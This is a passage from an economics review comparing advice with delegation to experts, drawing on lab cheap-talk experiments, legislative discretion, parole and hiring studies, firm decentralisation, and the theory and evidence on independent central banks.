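Workers almost always told the truth when interests agreed. In the conflict state, they admitted the conflict or declined to give information in only 2%, 7% and 12% of cases. Otherwise they lied, sometimes pointing to B and sometimes to C, as in the equilibrium with randomising, but in different proportions. At 0.75 they pointed to C in 54% of conflict cases, compared with 91% in equilibrium. Managers followed messages pointing to C in 50% of cases at 0.75 and 35% at 0.6, where the equilibrium requires 64%.

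Managers earned significantly more with advice than with delegation only at 0.6, where the equilibrium with randomising has its largest advantage. The difference was not significant at 0.75 or 0.4, so managers who kept the decision gave up little or nothing. At 0.4 their mistake was listening to the worker at all, since they would have earned more by choosing A every time than they did under either arrangement. When the worker pointed to B, they chose it in about 60% of cases, although A was more often the better choice.

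Past earnings partly explain who delegated. At 0.75, managers with a higher relative profit from delegation in the early rounds tended to be more willing to delegate later (correlation 0.60). Answers to a questionnaire about control, power and authority did not correlate significantly with delegating.

### Advice that is more honest than predicted

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, measured how much experts reveal when theory predicts they will reveal little. Their subjects, mostly UCLA undergraduates, played as senders and receivers. The sender saw a number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent a message about it, and the receiver then chose a whole number from 1 to 9. The receiver earned the most by matching the sender's number, but the sender wanted a choice higher by 0.5, 1.2, 2 or 4.

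In Cai and Wang's experiment, messages were more informative than Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts. With a bias of 4, messages should carry no information, but the correlation between the true number and the message was 0.39, and the correlation between the message and the receiver's choice was 0.54. With a bias of 2, the correlation between number and message was 0.73, compared with a predicted 0.50. Cai and Wang found no clear learning even over 31 rounds. Messages did become less informative as the bias grew, which the theory predicts.

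The extra honesty did not raise the receivers' earnings. With a bias of 4, they averaged 65.8 points, though they could have earned 71.6 by ignoring every message and always choosing 5. Cai and Wang attribute this to mismatches between subjects of different sophistication, such as when a trusting receiver is paired with a liar, or a receiver who discounts every message is paired with an honest sender.

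Cai and Wang's subjects could not delegate, but the payoff formula shows what a receiver would have earned by letting a self-interested sender choose the number.

| Bias | Predicted points from advice | Actual points from advice | Points if the sender had chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 110.0 | 101.8 | 102.0 to 110.0 |
| 1.2 | 95.4 | 93.5 | 102.0 |
| 2 | 87.4 | 83.7 | 88.9 |
| 4 | 71.6 | 65.8 | 62.9 |

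(With a bias of 0.5, the sender is usually indifferent between the true number and the next one up, so the last column gives a range.)

Receivers would have earned about 8 points more by delegating than they did with advice when the bias was 1.2, and about 5 points more when it was 2, even though the advice was unexpectedly honest. With a bias of 4, they should have decided alone. Biases of 2 and 4 on this scale correspond to roughly 0.2 and 0.4 in the regulator's example, so the ranking agrees with Dessein's. The last column assumes that delegates make no mistakes and show no generosity. Real delegates would sometimes err and sometimes be generous. In Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof's experiment, workers with full discretion chose the compromise in 13% to 24% of conflict cases.

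#### Why people tell the truth

In a survey of cheap-talk experiments, Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) call excessive communication a persistent theme. It may occur because senders dislike lying or because they expect the listener to be trusting. Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, designed an experiment to compare these two explanations and found that the vast majority of truthful messages were also the sender's best response, given what the sender believed about the other player.

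Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof's evidence supports the same conclusion. In a separate game where workers always benefited from exaggerating, 34% told the truth every time. But a worker's honesty in that game hardly predicted honesty in the conflict state of the main experiment. Workers who refused to lie in the separate game readily lied in the main experiment, where lying was only occasionally useful.

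A few trusting managers can be enough to keep the other workers honest when interests agree. Suppose the state is 2 and most managers would choose A whatever they heard. The worker loses nothing by telling the truth, and earns 100 points if the manager is trusting. This incentive disappears in the conflict state, where the worker gains most by deceiving a trusting manager. A real aversion to lying, as in Kartik's model, would help there too, but workers in the experiment showed little of it.

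#### The form of the conversation

When the level of agreement between interests was 0.6, workers who could only make factual statements were truthful in 15.7% of conflict cases, compared with 2.5% for those who could only recommend a project. A decision-maker may therefore learn slightly more by asking what the facts are than by asking what to do.

Free conversation had a much larger effect in *Managerial Leadership, Truth-Telling, and Efficient Coordination* (Brandts and Cooper, 2025). A manager and two agents gained if the agents acted together, but the agents wanted opposite outcomes, and only they knew which outcome maximized total earnings. The group could also settle on a safe outcome that required no information.

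When agents could send only prepared messages, they often lied, and managers who kept control did no better than the safe outcome. When everyone could chat freely, the agents almost never lied, and managers who kept control achieved about half of the possible gain over the safe outcome. Delegation never did better than the safe outcome, because the agents either failed to coordinate or chose the safe outcome themselves.

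Brandts and Cooper tried to reproduce the effect of chat by adding some of its features to the prepared messages. These additions had less than half of chat's effect on lying and no effect on earnings, and Brandts and Cooper do not know why free conversation works so well. Delegation is at a greater disadvantage in their game than in the regulator's example, where a single institute does not have to coordinate with anybody. But their results suggest that experiments with prepared messages, including those that provide much of the evidence against advice, may underestimate how well advice works when the adviser has to talk to the decision-maker.

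### More than one adviser

Legislatures usually hear from several members of a committee. Under an open rule, the committee only advises, and the legislature can choose any policy. Under a closed rule, a committee member proposes a policy, and the legislature can only accept it or veto it and keep the status quo. Battaglini, Lai and colleagues (2019) compared the two rules in *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees*, using two committee members with opposed biases.

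In theory, a second member greatly reduces the legislature's loss. On the 0-to-1 scale, with biases of 0.1 in opposite directions, the loss under the open rule can be as low as 0.0053 in the equilibrium that Gilligan and Krehbiel proposed, compared with 0.0308 with one adviser and 0.01 with full delegation to one expert. The closed rule should extract more information, but it lets a member tilt the policy toward their own preference.

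In the laboratory, the members did provide useful information despite their biases, though less when the biases were more extreme. With the less extreme biases, the open rule kept policy closer to the legislature's own aims, which outweighed any advantage the closed rule had in extracting information. It can therefore be sensible for a legislature to keep the decision when it can hear from opposing experts.

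Experiments also support part of Battaglini's idea of asking each adviser about a different dimension of a decision. Lai, Lim and Wang (summarised by Blume, Lai and Lim) found that decision-makers generally identified the true state more often with two advisers than with one. Vespa and Wilson found that the method worked reasonably well when each adviser's interests aligned with the decision-maker's along one of the two named dimensions. When they aligned along a mixture of both, the advisers exaggerated and the decision-maker no longer learned the full truth. The theory treats the two cases alike, but people evidently find the second much harder.

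### The reluctance to give up control

Some of the clearest evidence that people delegate too little comes from an experiment in which the expert must work to become informed. Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) based it on Aghion and Tirole's model and reported it in *The Lure of Authority*. A principal and an agent each chose how much effort to put into learning the value of various projects. Whoever held authority chose the project, and the principal could give that authority to the agent before either began work.

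When the agent's favourite project was also fairly good for the principal, delegating would have raised the principal's expected earnings, but principals delegated in only about 40% of these cases. Their own forecasts of the agents' effort implied that delegating would usually pay, so they had not underestimated the agents.

Fehr and colleagues trace much of the reluctance to a dislike of being overruled. When a principal delegates and the agent chooses its favourite project, the principal's payoff is the same whether or not the principal has discovered the projects' values. Yet principals who knew the values and saw the agent overrule them were less likely to delegate in the next round than principals who had learned nothing. In another version of the experiment, principals could not learn the values after delegating, so the agent could not overrule an informed principal. Delegation was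 less profitable in this version, but principals chose it significantly more often. This pattern is consistent with fear of regret, since an informed principal can see what keeping control would have earned.

Authority also changed how hard people worked. Those who held it put in more effort than maximized their earnings. Between 30% and 50% of subordinates, depending on the treatment, made no effort, even though a little would almost always have increased their earnings. Coats and Rankin (2016), in *The Delegation of Decision Rights*, likewise found that subordinates worked less when superiors asked them for information than when they let them decide. Superiors delegated less than they should have and earned less when they asked for information. These results count against Argenziano and colleagues' prediction that an adviser may work harder than a delegate, though neither experiment reproduces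 the conditions of that model.

#### Putting a price on authority

A person may refuse to delegate because of risk, or because they expect the expert to do badly. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, designed a method to remove these reasons and measure any remaining reluctance to delegate. Principals could keep a project decision or hand it to an agent, provided the agent's effort met a minimum level. The researchers found the point at which each principal was indifferent between the two.

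At that point, keeping control and delegating lead to different gambles over money. The researchers measured the certain sum that each gamble was worth to the principal. If the gamble from keeping control is worth 100 and the one from delegating 110, an indifferent principal must value control itself at 10.

Bartling and colleagues found that a large majority of subjects placed a positive value on control. In a 2013 working version of the study, principals sacrificed more than 16% on average to keep it. They gave up more when the stakes were higher and, surprisingly, when the two sides' interests were more aligned. If that pattern holds elsewhere, people are most attached to control when it would be safest to give it to an expert.

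Ferreira and colleagues (2020), in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, repeated the measurement in France and Japan and tried to separate the motives. Subjects in both countries valued control, but the only significant motive was self-reliance, not a desire for power or for independence from other people. This is hard to reconcile with an account based purely on resentment of the agent, though a self-reliant person might still regret having let somebody else choose.

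Someone who pays to keep control over their own decisions is not necessarily making a mistake, because they may value control for its own sake. But when a minister keeps control for that reason, the public bears the consequences of the worse decisions.

### From students to ministers

The stakes in these experiments are tiny. In Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof's game, the manager's best and worst outcomes in the conflict state differed by 110 points, or 44 euro cents. If people value control more when the stakes are higher, as Bartling and colleagues' results suggest, experiments with small payments will understate how much they value it. Officials may also want to delegate in order to shift blame for a decision, a motive studied in several experiments that Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof cite. Laboratory delegation rates are therefore poor predictors of how often a government would delegate. The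 finding that advice becomes less informative as aims diverge is more likely to hold outside the laboratory, because it recurs across different games, payoffs and forms of message.

Most subjects could also see the expert's bias in a payoff table, whereas a minister has to guess an agency's bias. Minozzi and Woon ran an experiment, described by Blume, Lai and Lim, in which each of two senders had a bias that only that sender knew. The senders exaggerated more and more over the 24 or 32 rounds. Receivers did well by averaging the two messages, but averaging would fail if all the available experts were biased in the same direction.

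Subjects in these games often learned the true state after each round and could adjust their trust in advisers. A government seeking advice about rare disasters seldom gets that feedback. The software also made delegation irrevocable by carrying out whatever a delegate chose, whereas a minister can often take a decision back.

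## Field studies: discretion in legislatures, firms and public services

Field studies can show whether decision-makers delegate to the experts they should choose according to theory. It is much harder to show that the resulting decisions were better, and most researchers who study legislatures do not try.

### Discretion in US laws

In 1987 Gilligan and Krehbiel applied the theory of advice to legislative committees. Committee members have to spend time learning a subject, and they have less reason to do so if the full chamber will use what they learn to rewrite their bill. The chamber may therefore gain by committing to a closed rule, which prevents amendments, as long as the committee's aims are fairly close to its own.

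Political scientists call the general version of this idea the ally principle. Hammond, Glazer and Bendor (2001), in *Theories of Delegation*, describe it as delegating to agents with similar goals. The regulator's example is consistent with this principle, since the best cap is looser for a less biased institute.

Testing the principle requires a measure of how much discretion a law grants. At one extreme, the Line Item Veto Act of 1996 gave the President authority to cancel individual spending items and certain tax benefits. *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers* (Epstein and O'Halloran, 1999) calls this authority unprecedented. Other laws fix rates and deadlines and leave officials little to decide.

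Epstein and O'Halloran measure how much discretion a law gives the executive. They start with the share of the law's main provisions that delegate authority to the executive, then reduce it according to how many kinds of constraint the law imposes, such as spending limits and reporting requirements. If half the provisions delegate authority and the law uses a fifth of the possible kinds of constraint, the score is 0.5 × (1 − 0.2), or 0.4. In major laws of the postwar decades, they found that Congress grants less discretion when the President belongs to the other party.

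Postell (2023), summarising this literature, adds that under divided government Congress prefers to delegate to officers whom the President cannot easily control. Farhang (2021) finds that in the recent era of polarisation Congress has increasingly designed laws to limit presidential and bureaucratic power. Congress also writes laws in more detail when it relies on lawsuits to supplement or replace agency enforcement.

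In *The Design of Laws Across Separation of Powers Systems*, a chapter of their 2002 book, Huber and Shipan argue that conflicting aims are only one of four influences on discretion. Another is disagreement between the two chambers of a legislature. In their work on US states, they measure discretion more simply, by the length of a statute, assuming that a longer law leaves an agency less to decide. Their case study of Michigan confirms that divided government matters.

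Boushey and McGrath (2016) argue that less professional state legislatures, whose members have less expertise of their own, have especially strong reasons to pass vague laws and let expert agencies fill in the details. This fits Dessein's result that delegation is more attractive to a decision-maker who knows less.

Legislatures therefore seem to adjust discretion in roughly the direction the theory recommends, but it is less clear whether they grant the right amount. Party labels are a crude guide to an agency's bias, and a law may be long simply because its subject is complicated. Bolton and Thrower (2015) say that empirical work has lagged behind theory largely because discretion is hard to measure.

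### When an ally is the wrong choice

The Line Item Veto Act does not fit the ally principle, because a Republican Congress gave the veto to a Democratic President. One possible explanation is that each member of Congress wants money for their own district, although most would prefer lower spending overall. A President who doesn't share those local interests can cut items that Congress would not. Hammond and colleagues include overcoming such commitment problems among the reasons to delegate. For the same reason, a government may choose a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does.

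An ally may also be less competent. Suppose one institute shares the regulator's aims exactly but makes errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, while another has a bias of 0.1 and makes no errors. Delegating to the ally leads to a loss of 0.04, four times the loss from delegating to the biased institute.

Bendor and Meirowitz (2004), in *Spatial Models of Delegation*, argue that most models share a narrow set of assumptions, and that researchers have therefore neglected some of the more plausible reasons for delegating. Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, change one assumption by letting the state take only a limited number of values instead of any value on a scale. They found that with this change, a decision-maker does not always prefer a slightly less biased expert when the bias is of intermediate size.

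### Why trusted experts make delegation look good

If decision-makers follow the ally principle, a simple comparison of delegated decisions with others will be misleading. Suppose a government deals with two agencies whose biases are 0.05 and 0.3. The losses from the regulator's example are as follows.

| Who decides | Loss with the agency whose bias is 0.05 | Loss with the agency whose bias is 0.3 |
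|---|---|---|
| The government, after taking advice | 0.0159 | 0.0833 |
| The agency, with full delegation | 0.0025 | 0.0900 |

A sensible government will delegate only to the first agency. An outsider would then see a loss of 0.0025 where the agency decides and 0.0833 where the government does, and might conclude that delegation reduces the loss by 0.081. The true reduction is 0.013, and delegating to the second agency as well would increase the loss. The comparison can also understate the benefit of delegation if politicians delegate their hardest problems to avoid blame.

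Mississippi gave its parole board more discretion in 2021 by making more prisoners eligible for parole. *Mississippi expanded parole and people are safely coming home*, by the campaign group FWD.us, reports that 71% of the people who became eligible under the new law did not return to prison within three years of release, compared with 62% of those who were already eligible. These figures do not show that the added discretion reduced reoffending, because the board tries to release people who will do well and the newly eligible group had committed different offences. A fair test requires a change in discretion that is unrelated to the quality of the people who exercise it.

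### Parole boards and fixed sentences

American judges used to set a range of prison time, such as ten years to life, and a parole board decided when to release the prisoner within that range. The board can see how a prisoner behaves after sentencing, which the judge cannot. Starting in the 1970s, many states replaced this discretion with fixed sentences, because conservatives thought the boards were too lenient and liberals thought they were corrupt and discriminatory.

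In *How Should Inmates Be Released from Prison?*, Kuziemko (2013) used a mass release of prisoners in Georgia to test whether the parole board's judgments contained useful information. In March 1981 the state needed several hundred prison beds, so it released non-violent prisoners in order of the release dates the board had already set. Some left only days early and others many months early. This let Kuziemko compare people who had served the same time but whom the board had meant to hold for different periods.

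Among 519 of these prisoners, each extra month the board had recommended was associated with a 3.7 percentage point higher chance of returning to prison within three years, while each extra month actually served was associated with a 3.4 percentage point lower chance. The board's recommendation still predicted returns to prison after Kuziemko controlled for age, criminal record, offence and employment, which suggests that the board knew things a simple formula would miss.

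Georgia later removed most of this discretion for some crimes. People convicted of these crimes after 1997, mostly robbery and assault, had to serve at least 90% of their sentences. This added only about two months to the average time served, so it mainly removed the hope of early release. Kuziemko compared these prisoners with others before and after the change, in a sample of about 30,500. The share who returned to prison within three years rose by 5.3 to 7.1 percentage points relative to the comparison group, a large increase given an overall average of 21.9%.

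The affected prisoners also broke prison rules about 13% more often than expected, excluding the most extreme cases. They completed fewer rehabilitation programmes, though Kuziemko treats that result as tentative because prisons were changing how they recorded completions.

Prisoners who think the parole board can recognise reform have a reason to reform, and a fixed release date removes that reason. An agency's discretion could have a similar effect on the firms it regulates, a benefit the regulator's example leaves out.

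However, Roodman (2017), in *The impacts of incarceration on crime*, reanalysed the Georgia data for Open Philanthropy, a funder of criminal justice reform, and found both results fragile. In the 1981 release, neither relationship was statistically significant when he counted felony reconvictions instead of returns to prison. He also suggests that the original pattern arose instead because a large, unexpected cut in time served changed how prisoners saw the justice system. Kuziemko's explanation requires the board to have judged risk almost perfectly, since the two effects cancel out so neatly.

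For the 90% rule, Roodman corrected several variables and classified prisoners by the date of their sentence rather than their crime. This gave an estimated increase in returns to prison of 5.5 percentage points, which was weakly significant. The estimate fell to 2.7 points after allowing for a time trend, and to 0.1 after also excluding returns without a felony charge. Roodman suspects that differences in time spent on parole distort the results, because officials can send parolees back to prison for minor violations. But the rule shortened parole, which should have reduced returns, so this does not explain why Kuziemko found an increase.

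Evidence from Arizona gives Kuziemko some support. Macdonald (2024), in *Truth in Sentencing, Incentives and Recidivism*, compared prisoners on either side of the cut-off for a law that ended discretion over release. Under the new law, rule infractions rose by 22% to 55% and enrolment in education fell by 24%. Reoffending rose by 4.8 percentage points, a 23% increase according to GCN (2024). Sentences also became 20% shorter, so losing the chance of parole may not explain the whole difference. In both states, prisoners behaved worse without parole, but the effect on later crime is less certain.

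Both studies compare a board's discretion with a release date fixed at sentencing. Neither considers a judge who asks the board for advice and then sets the date, so they do not test Dessein's claim that delegation is better than advice.

### Managers who overrule a hiring test

In the parole studies, the alternative to discretion was deciding without the latest information. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) instead studies employers that had just acquired a new source of information, a test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, from most to least promising. Managers saw the ratings but could still hire whomever they preferred. The data cover about 266,000 hires at 15 firms, for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work.

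The firms adopted the test at different times in different places, which let Hoffman and colleagues compare workers hired with and without it. The test lengthened the average stay in the job by just over 25%. Longer stays were valuable to the firms because half of the workers who left did so within 99 days, after weeks of paid training.

Managers often overruled the test. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone and passed over an applicant with a better rating. On average, the 445 managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. Those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation higher went with stays about 6% shorter, even among managers at the same location with similar applicants. If managers had overruled the test only when they knew something it had missed, those who made the most exceptions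 should have made the best hires.

The test also helped less where managers ignored it more often. It lengthened stays by about 26% at a location with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

The data do not record whether green applicants turned down offers, which would have given managers a good reason for some exceptions. But the results were similar when Hoffman and colleagues looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as hires. Among the 62,427 workers with a record of output per hour, there was also no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive people, as they might have done if they preferred productive workers to loyal ones.

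The most direct check uses applicants whom a manager passed over and then hired in a later month. Yellow applicants stayed about 12% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them, and green applicants stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them. The difference between green applicants and the yellow applicants hired ahead of them was only 4% and could have been due to chance.

Nobody assigned discretion at random in this study, and the firms did not require managers to follow the test, so the study cannot show that banning exceptions would have improved hiring. Limiting the number of exceptions, a form of limited delegation, might work better than a ban because managers could save them for the cases where they were surest.

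Hoffman and colleagues also cannot tell whether the managers wanted different workers from those the firm wanted or judged applicants badly. Feedback on how earlier hires turned out might correct poor judgment, but it would do little if the managers' aims differed from the firm's. In either case, the test reduced the firm's need to learn from its managers, much as published accident data did for the regulator.

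### Decentralised firms in a recession

Delegation should become more attractive when conditions become less predictable. If an upheaval doubled the range of dangers consistent with the accident data, the regulator's loss from deciding alone would rise from 0.0075 to 0.03, while its loss from delegating to the institute would stay at 0.01.

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2021), in *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times*, tested a similar prediction using surveys of firms in ten OECD countries and of manufacturing plants in the United States. On this view, which they call "localist", a crisis favours delegation because it makes local knowledge more valuable. On the rival "centralist" view, a crisis favours control by headquarters because it requires tough decisions, such as closing plants, that local managers may resist.

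The results favoured the localist view. In the sectors that the 2008–09 recession hit hardest, firms that had already given more power to plant managers did better than centralised ones and were more likely to survive. Aghion and colleagues estimate that such differences in organisation account for about 15% of the differences between countries in economic growth after the crisis. But they think decentralisation is suboptimal in many environments.

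The firms had chosen how far to decentralise before the recession, so they could not have been reacting to it. But they had not chosen at random. A firm with capable plant managers would be more willing to delegate to them and might also cope better with a crisis. Comparing badly hit sectors with others removes any advantage such a firm has in all conditions, but not an advantage that good managers provide only when times are hard.

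## Historical and cross-country evidence: independent central banks

During the American Revolution, the Continental Congress financed the war by printing money until its currency was almost worthless. Its members knew without expert advice what more printing would do, but they always needed the money, so nobody could rely on a promise to stop. As the Supreme Court recounts in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), Congress realised it would have to "tie its own hands" and put the power to create money elsewhere, which led to the Bank of North America.

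Modern governments let central banks set interest rates for much the same reason. In Dessein's model, a decision-maker delegates to use what the expert knows, despite the expert's bias. With interest rates, the bias is the main reason to delegate. A finance minister who knew everything the central banker knows could still gain by handing interest rates to someone who dislikes inflation more than society does.

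Central banks may also know more than governments. Romer and Romer (2000), in *Federal Reserve Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates*, found that the Federal Reserve's staff forecast inflation more accurately than commercial forecasters. But a government that lacked only information could ask for the forecasts. Advice doesn't help a government that can't keep its promises, because the government still makes the decision.

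### Why a promise of low inflation fails

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, used the term time inconsistency for the problem that the best plan to announce in advance stops being the best plan to follow once other people have acted on the announcement. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model*, developed the argument for the case of inflation.

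Workers and firms agree on wages before they know what inflation will be. If prices then rise faster than they expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms and firms produce more. Let π be inflation, πᵉ the inflation that people expected, and ε a random shock that averages zero. Output, measured from its normal level, is

y = π − πᵉ + ε

and society's loss is

loss = π² + λ(y − k)²

Society wants zero inflation and output k above normal, perhaps because taxes and monopolies hold normal output down. The weight λ measures how much society cares about output compared with inflation.

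Take λ = 1 and k = 1, with no shock. If the government promises zero inflation and keeps its promise, the loss is 1. But once people have set wages expecting zero inflation, the government can raise inflation to 0.5, which raises output by 0.5 and cuts the loss to 0.5. People who foresee this expect 0.5, and the government's best choice is then 0.75. The process stops only when expected and actual inflation are both 1. Output is then no higher than normal and the loss is 2, twice what it would be if the government could keep its promise.

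More generally, a government that takes expectations as given will choose

π = λ(πᵉ + k − ε)/(1 + λ)

The shock averages zero and people's expectations are right on average, so πᵉ = λ(πᵉ + k)/(1 + λ), which gives πᵉ = λk. Average inflation is therefore λk, which brings society no benefit.

### A banker who dislikes inflation, but not too much

In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, Rogoff (1985) supposed that the government hands the decision to a banker whose weight on output is w instead of λ. By the same reasoning, average inflation is then wk, so a lower weight means lower inflation. However, a banker who cares less about output also does less to protect it from shocks. Output departs from normal by ε/(1 + w), so a banker with w = 1 halves the effect of every shock, while a banker with w = 0 does nothing to reduce it.

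If the variance of the shock is σ², society's expected loss is

loss = λk² + w²k² + σ²(λ + w²)/(1 + w)²

The first term arises because output averages k less than society would like, and the choice of banker does not affect it. The second is the loss from average inflation, and the third is the loss from shocks.

When λ, k and σ² all equal 1, the expected loss is 2.5 if the banker shares society's weight and 2.0 if the banker cares only about inflation. The loss is lowest, at about 1.73, when the banker's weight is about 0.31.

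Whenever there are shocks, the best weight w lies between zero and society's own weight. Reducing w slightly from society's weight lowers average inflation noticeably and worsens the response to shocks only negligibly, because society's weight gives the best response. Raising w slightly from zero improves the response to shocks noticeably and does almost no harm through average inflation.

The bigger the shocks, the closer the banker's aims should be to society's. With no shocks, the government should appoint a banker who cares only about inflation. With a shock variance of 4, the best weight is about 0.53, and a banker who cares only about inflation produces a loss of 5, compared with 4 for one who shares society's weight.

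Delegation works only if the government cannot take the decision back. Once people expect inflation of 0.31, the government would prefer 0.65. Overruling the banker would reduce society's loss by 0.24 in a year without a shock, and by about 1.5 in a year when a shock of −2 has caused a recession. McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence*, objected that delegation only moves the problem. A government that cannot commit to low inflation has to be able to commit to leaving the banker alone, and the model does not explain why the second promise is easier to keep. One answer is that people can see a government dismiss a banker or repeal a law, but cannot easily tell whether a rise in inflation was deliberate.

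### Contracts, override clauses and inflation caps

Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, proposed changing the banker's pay instead of looking for a banker with unusual aims. Suppose the banker shares society's weight but loses 2λk (2 in the example) for each unit of inflation. Average inflation falls to zero, and the banker still responds to shocks exactly as society would want. The expected loss is 1.5, the same as if the government could keep its promises. The penalty does not depend on the shock, so the government does not need to know what the banker knows. But the government would have to impose the penalty after unexpected inflation, just when it was enjoying the higher output. New Zealand's 1989 central bank law, which let the government dismiss the governor for missing an agreed inflation target, came fairly close to Walsh's proposal.

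A government could instead keep the right to overrule the banker but face a penalty for using it. In *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, Lohmann (1992) found that the best penalty is above zero but not prohibitive. Suppose the penalty is 1, the banker's weight is 0.31 and people expect inflation of 0.31. The banker can then ignore the government unless a shock is worse than about −1.4. In a deeper recession, the banker raises inflation just enough to keep the government from overruling. People would foresee this, so they would expect slightly more inflation. The government never overrules the banker, but its power to do so still changes policy in the worst years, when Rogoff's banker would be too rigid.

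In the United Kingdom, the Bank of England Act 1998 lets the Treasury give the Bank directions on monetary policy in extreme economic circumstances, but a direction lapses after 28 days unless Parliament approves it.

*The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe, 2005) combines the government's inability to keep a promise with the banker's private information. The banker shares society's aims, and everyone can see inflation, but only the banker sees the state of the economy. A strict rule would prevent surprise inflation but waste the banker's information. In this model, the best arrangement is a cap on inflation, similar to the cap on a biased regulator's rules, or no discretion at all if the temptation to inflate is strong enough. The cap does not need to depend on past inflation.

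In the example, a banker who shares society's aims always sets inflation 1 higher than a government that could commit would. If shocks are uniformly distributed with variance 1, the best cap is about 0.27, and it binds about 69% of the time. If k were above about 1.73, the cap would always bind, leaving the banker no discretion.

| Who sets inflation, and how | Average inflation | Society's expected loss |
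|---|---|---|
| The government, or a banker with society's weight | 1 | 2.5 |
| A banker who cares only about inflation | 0 | 2.0 |
| A banker with society's weight and the best cap | 0.19 | 1.85 |
| A banker with the best weight, 0.31 | 0.31 | 1.73 |
| A banker with society's weight and Walsh's contract | 0 | 1.5 |

A cap does a little worse than Rogoff's banker here, but it requires less of the government, which only has to observe inflation rather than judge a candidate's private attitude to it. Many real mandates also limit what the bank may aim for. In the UK, for example, the government sets the inflation target and the Bank of England chooses the interest rate it thinks will meet the target.

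### Independence and inflation across countries

Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988. They scored each central bank's independence from 1 to 4 by averaging two earlier indices. Inflation averaged about 3% in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8% in New Zealand and Spain, which had the least independent. The correlation between independence and inflation was about −0.84.

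They found no clear relation between independence and economic growth, unemployment or the stability of output. Many readers concluded that independence had no drawbacks. The finding is also a puzzle for Rogoff's model, in which replacing a banker who weighs inflation against output as society does with the best banker raises the variance of output from 0.25 to 0.58. Perhaps politicians also cause shocks, for instance by stimulating the economy before elections, and an independent bank removes those shocks even though it responds less to others.

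In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) extended the comparison to 72 countries. They scored central bank laws on 16 criteria, such as who appoints the governor, how long the governor serves and how much the bank may lend to the government. Greater legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries, but not in developing ones.

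In developing countries, the law was often a poor guide to how independent a central bank was in practice. A government that can replace the bank's governor at will has not really delegated the decision, so Cukierman and colleagues also counted how often governors changed. Argentina had almost one new governor a year, while governors in some other countries stayed for decades. Among developing countries, those with faster turnover tended to have higher inflation.

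#### Does independence cause low inflation?

A country whose voters hate inflation may make its central bank independent, but it might have kept inflation low anyway. Posen made this case in *Declarations Are Not Enough* (1995), arguing that independence lasts only where a powerful group, usually the financial sector, defends it. He used factors such as a country's banking structure and party system to measure how strongly and effectively its financial sector was likely to oppose inflation. This measure predicted both independence and low inflation, and once he controlled for it, independence did little to help predict inflation.

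Campillo and Miron (1997), in *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?*, studied 62 countries from 1973 to 1994. After they controlled for factors such as openness to trade, political instability, public debt and earlier inflation, central bank independence did little to explain inflation. Openness and a government's need for revenue mattered more.

Turnover is open to the same objection, since a governor may lose the job because inflation is high. Dreher, Sturm and de Haan (2008) found evidence for this in *Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose Their Job?*

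Another test is how large a recession it takes to bring inflation down. If independence makes low inflation credible, people should expect lower inflation as soon as an independent bank announces it, and the bank should need a smaller recession to achieve it. *Central Bank Independence and Disinflationary Credibility* (Posen, 1998) found no sign that rich countries with independent banks needed smaller recessions to reduce inflation. This is evidence against the mechanism in Rogoff's model more than against independence itself, because a bank can also lower inflation by being willing to cause a recession that a minister would avoid.

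Later researchers have had better data, but they still disagree. Romelli (2022), in *The political economy of reforms in Central Bank design*, scored 154 countries from 1972 to 2017 on 42 features of their central bank laws, so researchers can compare the same country before and after a reform. He found that reforms often followed reforms in neighbouring countries or loans from the International Monetary Fund. This outside pressure weakens Posen's objection for those countries, because their reforms did not simply reflect local voters' dislike of inflation. But governments that borrow from the IMF usually change many other policies at the same time.

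In *More effective than we thought*, Garriga and Rodriguez (2020) found that greater legal independence of central banks was associated with lower inflation in 118 developing countries, contrary to the earlier result. In *Estimating the effect of central bank independence on inflation*, Baumann, Schomaker and Rossi (2021) used an explicit model of what causes inflation and statistical methods designed for factors that change over time. They found no strong support for the claim that long-lasting independence lowers inflation.

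#### Britain's switch from advice to delegation

Before May 1997, Britain's finance minister, the Chancellor, set interest rates after a monthly meeting with the governor of the Bank of England. From 1994 the government published the minutes of these meetings, so anyone could see what the Bank had advised and whether the Chancellor had followed it. On 6 May 1997, five days after an election, the new government announced that the Bank would set rates itself.

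The announcement surprised investors. *Central Bank Independence and Inflation Expectations* (Spiegel, 1998) compared the prices of ordinary and inflation-protected British government bonds and found that investors' long-term inflation expectations fell by roughly half a percentage point.

The Bank had the same staff and the same forecasts before and after the announcement, so the fall is hard to explain by better information. The fall suggests that investors trusted the Bank to keep inflation low more than they trusted a Chancellor advised by the Bank. This evidence concerns expectations after a single event, but it comes closer to testing delegation against advice than the comparisons between countries do.

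### What political pressure does

A central bank may give in to a government that never formally overrules it. *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (Drechsel, 2024) uses archival records to count personal contacts between US presidents and Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016. Richard Nixon had about 160, and Bill Clinton had six.

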